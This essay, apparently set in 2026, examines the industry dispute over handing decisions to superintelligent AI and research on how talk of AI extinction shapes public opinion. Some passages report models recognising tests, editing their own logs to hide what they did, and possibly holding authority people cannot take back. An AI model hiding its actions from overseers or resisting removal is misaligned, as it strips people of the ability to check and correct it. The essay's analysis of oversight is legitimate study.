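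Bryson is optimistic, and titled a May 2025 talk *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*. For public administration, she and Chris Schmitz propose keeping human lines of accountability clear, ensuring that officials can verify that the AI they use is working correctly, and using AI only where it does not weaken a government's legitimacy or its care for the public. These conditions are sensible for a system that officials can inspect, but much harder to meet when a model may recognise that it is being tested, which Anthropic warned investors its models might do. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers can detect some failures of control before release, but it does not show how many they miss.

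Better engineering would address Wiener's worry more fully than Sparrow's. A reliable way to make AI follow instructions would protect people from a machine that misunderstood them or had aims of its own. It would also make the AI more useful to anyone who wanted to dominate other people, so as control improves, it matters more who may give the instructions.

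## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to superintelligence

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should let superintelligent systems run its affairs. They called this a handover, meaning that people would deliberately transfer decision-making authority to AI systems rather than lose it in a machine rebellion. People might do this because they expected the AI to use that authority better than they had.

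### The "silent consensus"

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he wanted people "to deeply control the future". People took this as a reference to his rival Amodei, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted the opposite, a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this the "silent consensus" and said he despised it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thought the industry lacked "a positive vision for our institutional future" and urged people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

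On 11 November, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described in *Handing over humanity* a conversation with a man building AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could now stop it from being built. He most feared that everyone might die.

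After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had met many people who regarded rule by a kind AI as one of the better outcomes. She objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. She considers the people building AI sincere, but says that working close to a technology does not make someone good at predicting its effect on society.

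The word "handoverism" spread quickly after that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the venture capitalist Bill Gurley with bringing it to a much larger audience on 16 November. Two days later, OpenAI published the Harvard lecture as an essay. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, says that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

It is hard to tell how many people hold the view. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the companies. Ball calls it "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Both are impressions from well-placed people, and Ball works for Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher, has disavowed the supposed consensus.

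### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

Anthropic became the centre of the dispute on 25 November, when Mills (2026) described in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* a view that she called common inside the company. Unnamed sources familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control.

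Amodei's own remarks, which Mills lists separately, were narrower. He spoke about particular fields, such as safety and research, and said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions. The report also mentions an Anthropic slide that came out during litigation, with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believed in 2026.

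Rival executives spoke on the record without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk repeated his long-standing prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. Minsky said something similar in 1970.

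Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he made a comparison with autocracy, arguing that it might decide more efficiently than a democracy but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover at a New York Times conference earlier that month.

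Amodei then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He complained that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who himself promises AI that always serves people, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also had commercial reasons to reply, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares fell below their IPO-day price on the day of the exchange.

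His denial was a better answer to the headline than to the article, because the headline was about surrendering free will and the article's first sentence was about surrendering "some decision-making power". Free will is the wrong idea here, because a woman living under an AI government could still choose whom to marry and what to believe, though she would lose her say in the laws. But "some decision-making power" covers almost anything, and Mowshowitz suggests that his current coding session with Claude already counts.

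Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts went through full corporate approval. Both could be right, since other leaders' statements are good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about Amodei.

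The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a different complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines. Democracies rarely vote on a technology before somebody builds it, so the same objection would rule out much ordinary invention. The objection is stronger for AGI, which Amodei himself expects to change nearly everything, and it applies equally to OpenAI.

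### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed "evolving limits" on that difference, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as a call for the AI companies to agree on limits. In an earlier statement with Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Brockman wanted the public to set the limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

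In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a limit that can rise may still restrain a company in the meantime. A city that raises its speed limit as cars get better brakes still has a speed limit. But in that example someone other than the drivers decides when the brakes are good enough, and the two principles don't specify who would decide when a company's limits can rise.

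The wording "relative to people" is also ambiguous. Altman wrote in an accompanying post that the limits could increase "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, every better model would raise the limit for the next one.

The statement suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Companies can measure perplexity precisely, but it captures only part of what an AI system can do. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 test when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning, although its ability to predict text was the same.

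A cap on intelligence also does not determine how much authority people give to AI. A legislature could grant permanent powers to a fairly stupid system or only consult a brilliant one. The cap would help mainly by keeping AI simple enough for people to judge its decisions and take back any power they gave it.

### Tasks, decisions and authority

Much of the dispute comes from using "handing over" for three very different arrangements. In a hospital, an AI could be given a task, such as planning a course of radiotherapy for a doctor to approve. It could be given a reversible decision, such as setting the order of the waiting list, where a patient can appeal to somebody who can change it. Or it could be given authority over the hospital that people cannot take back, because it would resist or because no one else remembers how to do the job.

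Taking back authority is different from undoing harm. A government can ban self-driving cars the day after a fatal crash, even though it can't undo the crash. A doctor's mistakes can also be permanent, but patients still benefit from being able to dismiss the doctor.

Amodei's examples fall under all three headings:

| Example | What Amodei said | Kind of arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, designing a cancer drug, writing software | More autonomy for AI is desirable in many cases | A task |
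| Life-critical and safety-critical cases | "We really want to turn it over" | A task or a reversible decision, if people can still step in |
| Leading research | AI will give orders to people and to other AI systems | Decisions that funders and universities can reverse |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Perhaps needed if adversaries use them first | Irreversible acts, under authority that may be hard to withdraw |
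| Distributing resources | AI might do this in one possible future economy | Possibly authority that people cannot take back |

The remark about safety-critical cases, from a New York Times interview in February 2026, sounds the most like a general handover. Without more detail, it could refer to an automatic brake, which is uncontroversial, or to a system that decides which patients get intensive care. A hospital could use even the second kind of system without losing control, as long as doctors could overrule it in time and kept enough skill to know when they should.

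Research is a borderline case. In November 2024 Amodei imagined AI systems as principal investigators, the scientists who lead a laboratory, with people carrying out their orders. A university can close such a laboratory if it dislikes the results. Closing it is harder if the research produces better AI, because the people deciding may have to ask an AI what the laboratory has been doing.

Letting an AI distribute resources comes closest to giving it permanent authority, because people who depend on it for their income would find it hard to remove. Amodei offered this as one possibility, not a plan, and suggested that the AI's judgements about what to reward could derive from human values. That would make the payments fairer, but it would not make the AI easier to remove.

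People can also lose authority without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. A parliament in that position could still have the legal right to switch off its AI, but it would not know what would happen if it did.

### The argument from competence

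The best-known reason for handing over decisions is that AI will make better ones. Mills attributes this thinking to Amodei and others. They reason that if AI is proven to be better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI will make better decisions than people in some field.
2. If people refuse those decisions, some of them will die who could have lived.
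3. Only a very good reason could justify those deaths.
4. People should therefore give AI authority over the field.

Supporters of handing decisions to superintelligence usually give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and that self-driving cars would kill 200. Each year of delay would mean 800 more deaths, and the pleasure of driving does not seem a good enough reason to accept them.

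Self-driving cars suit the argument because nearly everyone agrees that a good journey ends without a crash, and there are enough journeys to compare. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, about 300 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are safer. Even then, the car would have very little authority, because the passenger still chooses the destination, the government still sets the speed limit, and either can stop using the car.

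A criminal trial is less straightforward. The accused either committed the crime or didn't, so an AI could be right more often than a jury, and people who care about innocent defendants should take that seriously. But the accused is also entitled to hear the reasons for a verdict, challenge them and appeal. A court could get much of the benefit by having an AI check every conviction for signs of error while human judges made the final decision.

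The questions a parliament decides may have no correct answer for an AI to find. Whether to spend more on pensions or on schools depends partly on facts, but also on what citizens owe one another. Those who lose the vote accept the result largely because they took part and may win next time. If an AI predicted voters' wishes perfectly, it could pass the same laws, but citizens would have lost the power to make them. This is what Amodei means by legitimacy, which he thinks people should never sacrifice for efficiency or security.

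"Never" is too strong for ordinary politics. If a parliament's health policy killed 5,000 more people a year than an AI's policy would, the victims would take little comfort in its democratic origins. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, partly because specialists decide better than politicians facing an election. They still govern because they can change the law and take the power back. Competence is therefore a good reason to follow an AI's advice, and often to let it decide, but not yet a reason to make the arrangement permanent.

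The case for a permanent handover also assumes that people would do more harm by keeping a veto than by giving it up. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 major decisions, of which 990 are good and ten are bad. People with a veto stop five of the bad ones but also wrongly block 50 of the good ones. The veto is worth having only if the harm from the average bad decision is more than ten times the benefit of the average good one. Anyone who thinks a single bad decision could end civilisation should therefore keep the veto, even if people will mostly use it to block good decisions.

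Scott Alexander accepts the case for a permanent handover if people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. In that case, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". In an essay that Teslo discusses, Alexander describes several versions of handover. Parekh gives their names as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo understands Alexander to prefer the God version.

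Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent enough. That is a serious problem because people would discover a mistake about its benevolence only after losing the power to correct it. Sparrow would object even if the AI was benevolent, because people would still be living under domination. People would also lose the least by keeping a veto if the AI was as good as Alexander imagines, because it could usually explain its decisions well enough to persuade them not to use the veto.

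### The argument from inevitability

Someone can expect a handover without wanting one. Ball says of the silent consensus, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and denies that it rests on agreement that the outcome is good. He later told Axios that some people do think it good. The argument from inevitability needs no judgement either way:

1. AI will become better than people at running companies and governments.
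2. Organisations that let AI run them will outcompete those that do not.
3. Nobody can prevent every organisation from doing this.
4. Control will therefore pass to AI, whatever people would prefer.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, supports the second step. He writes that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than betting on the future of machines. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose its customers to one that does not.

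Ball disputes how fast this is happening. He argues that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, and it fits the slow growth of productivity. It is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because companies may need time to reorganise. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and his view can be tested by whether companies run by AI alone start to beat human competitors. If they do, he expects that many basic principles of liberalism may have to "go out the window".

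The third step depends on who might prevent the handover. Teslo said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. As with AGI itself, a government that can bind all the companies may be able to prevent what one company cannot.

Even if handover were certain, that would not be a reason to hurry it. People go to the doctor even though they know they will eventually die. Similarly, someone who believed handover was inevitable could reasonably work to delay it or to improve the AI that would take charge.

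Mowshowitz dislikes handover but doubts that anyone has a better plan for a world with superintelligence. He considers the alternatives he knows of either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and to keep untrustworthy systems too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's work but points out that the plan would need a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. He concludes that the only plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. On this view, the decision that matters is whether to build it, because handover becomes hard to avoid only after somebody does.

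### Oversight inside the companies

Two and a half months before the Axios report, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that AI companies were already giving up oversight in their own laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. People do not have enough attention to supervise all the agents doing this work, so they will depend on reports that AI systems write about one another's work.

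Simple arithmetic supports Piper. If 1,000 researchers oversaw 200,000 agents, each would have 200 to watch, with less than two and a half minutes per agent in an eight-hour day. Piper also describes a future in which two years of research takes two weeks. At that speed, a committee that spent a week reviewing an experiment would fall about a year's worth of research behind.

Managers don't watch everything their employees do either, and they can still run a company by setting goals, checking samples of the work and firing people. That works when managers have accurate records that they can understand. Piper notes that today's models have sometimes edited their own logs to hide what they were doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". So the company could still switch off its data centre,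 but its staff would be less likely to know when to do it.

Piper's evidence that this is happening comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic wrote that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Her timing is less certain, because she writes that the plan is for the spring of 2027 but quotes an OpenAI date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

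These plans make the public quarrel look odd. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* requires powerful systems to stay "subject to human control", and its *Introducing AI Futures* calls for human institutions to "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs". In June, Altman said OpenAI did not want to automate everything, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. A company can automate research without wanting to automate everything, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But AI research is the kind of work where losing human oversight could do the most damage, and OpenAI is automating it about as eagerly as Anthropic.

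Amodei's complaint about slogans is therefore largely fair, but it also applies to him, because he defends democratic control while his company delegates more of its research to AI. In his reply he accepted that developers may have to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors, because its abilities could otherwise grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. Outsiders could compare the companies better if they knew how much of this work AI already does. Mowshowitz notes that the group Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on this.

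The companies offered different things on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would restrain the whole industry, but only if the industry accepted them. Hours earlier, Amodei had announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model and a rule that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic can keep that rule without anyone's agreement. Two weeks is a short wait at today's pace, but at the pace Piper describes it would hold back two years' worth of research, which would give Anthropic a much stronger reason to abandon the rule.

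## What talk of superintelligence does to public opinion

Altman, Wang and Amodei argued publicly about handing control to AI, and all three said that people should stay in charge. Critics have long worried that talk of superintelligence, and above all of human extinction, draws public attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, fake images and invasions of privacy. This distraction argument is a claim about the effects of talk, so researchers can test it.

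### The distraction argument, step by step

In June 2023 the journal Nature put the argument into the headline of an editorial: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found many articles and interviews that made the same point but hardly any careful scholarly statement of it, so they wrote one themselves. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

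1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

Another premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

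Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of them. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have prompted both the investment and the worry. They seem right about warnings, but less clearly so about promises of superintelligence, because OpenAI later raised money explicitly for AGI research.

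Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco and energy executives dominated discussions of their own industries while playing risks down, which suggests that executives are prominent because of their money and power, whatever they say about risk.

There is less evidence about whether companies steer the discussion. The main example is Google's response in 2024, when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures. Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so at least one company was paying attention to a present problem that embarrassed it. But one apology is weak evidence about an industry, and Altman and Amodei have since written at length about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues' example of a politician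 is California's governor, who signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk.

They also reject the inference that the four effects amount to distraction, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this useless. They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported".

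The paper's evidence is worth checking because its second author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Much of that evidence comes from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations and Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady. So interest in present harms did not collapse, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about AI one year, 60 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms would have doubled while its share fell from 60% to 40%, so either side could cite these figures in support.

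In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to Nature's editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is a million times higher. Price's principle gives a good reason to take the risk seriously even if most experts doubt it. It doesn't determine how to divide money and time between that risk and others, and Price wants the same community to work on both.

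Many scholars believe that the distraction is real. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 academics who study AI and its future. They complained that popular stories swing between AI as a silver bullet and AI as a threat, and leave out what people might want from it in everyday life. The paper concludes that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. But it relies on what experts thought the public believed, and the researchers did not interview the public.

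### What happened when people read the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

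A computer randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated various possible outcomes of AI. In February they rated whether AI was capable of causing them, in May how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened, and in June all three.

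The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential risk and those who read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69, so without the correction, three or four tests would have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | February | May | June |
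|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in February it made them slightly more worried. Every group in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

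The fall of 0.42 in May is in the direction the distraction argument predicts, and its p-value after correction was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The June experiment did not reproduce it. June's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely among Americans. The June experiment was also the better test, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas each participant in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each type. However, half of the May participants were British, so there could still be a real effect in Britain.

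Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. This is strange, since the end of humanity would matter far more than a wave of misinformation. Some participants may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad. They could also give every risk the highest score, while an editor with limited space or a charity with a limited budget has to choose between risks.

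The experiments therefore refute the simple version of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such talk, because each person saw five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Headlines are also less persuasive than a friend's opinion or a film. The critics mostly worry about institutions, and no survey of the public would detect a foundation moving its grants from privacy to extinction risk. Researchers would have to follow newsrooms, grant-makers and parliaments over several years to test for such changes.

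### Tools, friends and gods

Most Americans compare AI to more ordinary things than the servants, gods and pets that are common in talk about superintelligence. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 people a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the answers into 20 groups, of which the most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). A genie or similar magical being accounted for 4%, and a god for 1% (141 people).

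These people were describing the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so the results do not show how they pictured superintelligence. Still, comparing AI to a god meant something different to them than it does in Alexander's essay or Anthropic's old slide. One person said AI is like a god "because it knows everything", which makes it closer to an oracle than a ruler. People who chose this comparison trusted AI more than others did. Only 57 people called it a thief, and they trusted it less.

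The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period, according to Cheng and colleagues, who used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each comparison better than "it". Warmth, measured by how close the wording was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The public was apparently coming to see AI more as a servant, or at least a helpful colleague, at a time when newspapers were publishing many warnings about extinction.

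None of this shows that metaphors change anyone's mind. People may call ChatGPT a friend because they already trust it, and Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot establish causes. The metaphors also predicted little of the variation in trust. Age, sex, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of it. Adding the 20 types of metaphor explained another 3%, and adding warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%, leaving almost four fifths unexplained.

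To find out whether words change attitudes, researchers have to assign the wording at random. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, did this with 954 people and eight pairs of imaginary products, such as two self-driving vehicles or two health apps. They described one product in each pair in human terms, as something that knows, decides or tells, and the other in mechanical terms, then asked people which they would trust more. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the human-sounding product. In the first of the two studies, products that seemed to think did have an advantage, and people chose them about 56% of the time when they imagined using the product themselves. But the product itself seemed to matter more than the wording.

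Emily Bender, who regards AGI as a myth, co-wrote the paper. She and her colleagues started from the concern that human-like language makes people trust machines too much, so she had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. However, the finding covers only one or two short paragraphs about a fictional product, so it is little evidence of how a lifetime of robot films affects people.

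Wording seems to affect whom people blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Petersen and Almor presented AI systems either as agents or as instruments. The wording influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. This is relevant to Bryson's fear that companies will use their machines as excuses.

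No experiment appears to have directly compared the words "tool", "servant" and "agent", or tested whether calling superintelligence a "master" makes people want to regulate it. It would not be hard for researchers to run one by giving everyone the same list of abilities, changing only the label, and asking what the government should do.

Two experiments come fairly close to testing how talk of superintelligence affects public opinion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites one by Heinrich and Witko, in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The other, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), concerned giving government work to AI, a modest form of the handover that the industry argued about. Telling people about the benefits of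 using AI for routine tasks raised their trust in government a little. People who were told about the risks of delegating such work trusted government less, felt more strongly that they were losing control, and became less willing to delegate. So talk about losing control can change attitudes, at least when it concerns AI in a tax office rather than superintelligence.

### What Americans say they want

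In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so people did not treat the two as competing priorities. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

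Fear of extinction is also common, but it is not the main fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread, and the poll found people much more worried that other people would use AI to do harm. The 2024 experiments had found a similar order of priorities.

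Many people want a human involved even when AI is more accurate. An earlier survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than a person, and 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a person alone and 3% on AI alone. This weakens the argument from competence, at least as a prediction of what voters will accept. It does less to weaken the argument itself, since people might change their minds if a doctor's second opinion led to more deaths.

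The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found even larger majorities for keeping AI under control. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Questions like these tend to attract agreement, and hardly anyone would argue against an off switch for a dangerous machine. The questions also leave out what the switch would cost, how it would work and who would control it.

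Support for a ban depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Common Dreams reported that in September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and 68% supported it. But the AI Policy Institute found that support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI ranged from 63% to 21%, depending only on the alternative respondents were offered.

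In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* reported a survey of 2,000 adults, in which just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, from the same month, reported that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. In their statement, the celebrities asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and there was "strong public buy-in", which is closer to the pause than to a permanent ban.

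| Date | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | Just under two thirds |
| October 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI (Transformer) | 30% |
| June 2026 | Ban AI more powerful than today's until proven safe, or have no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% for the ban |
| June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% for the ban |
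| September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence (Common Dreams) | 68% |

Campaigners for a ban can accurately quote 68%, and their opponents can accurately quote 21%. The most natural reading is that a large majority wants somebody to restrain AI companies and will support whichever restraint is offered. When offered safety rules as an alternative to a ban, most people prefer the rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, similarly concludes that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. A smaller majority opposes superintelligence in particular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that just over half of voters opposed companies building it.

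Wanting safety does not depend on believing that superintelligence is near. The Future of Life Institute found that few Americans expected AI at the level of human experts to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a preference for safety when they asked only about AI in workplaces, policing and war. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky, although this doesn't show that warnings had made them see it that way.

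### Whether the warnings changed opinion

The timing suggests that the alarm of September 2026 did not create the public's distrust of AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025. This was six months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The demand for an off switch also came before the alarm, in June. However, warnings about extinction had been in the news since 2023 and may have had an effect too gradual to link to a single date.

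Ordinary experience explains suspicion of AI at least as well as warnings about superintelligence do. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes towards AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical about its overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who cannot find a first job as a programmer can become suspicious of AI without hearing about superintelligence. If the warnings were driving opinion, people who heard more of them should have changed their minds more. A survey that followed the same people for several years could test this.

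Votes against data centres show how strong opposition can become without any belief in AGI. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that they sided against the industry nearly every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026), opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, which are objections that would apply to any data centre, whether or not it was used for AI.

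A town that turns away a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue, so these votes are better evidence of what motivates people than poll answers are. The votes also count against the distraction argument, because voters were still paying close attention to their water less than two months after AI researchers had warned on front pages about the end of humanity.

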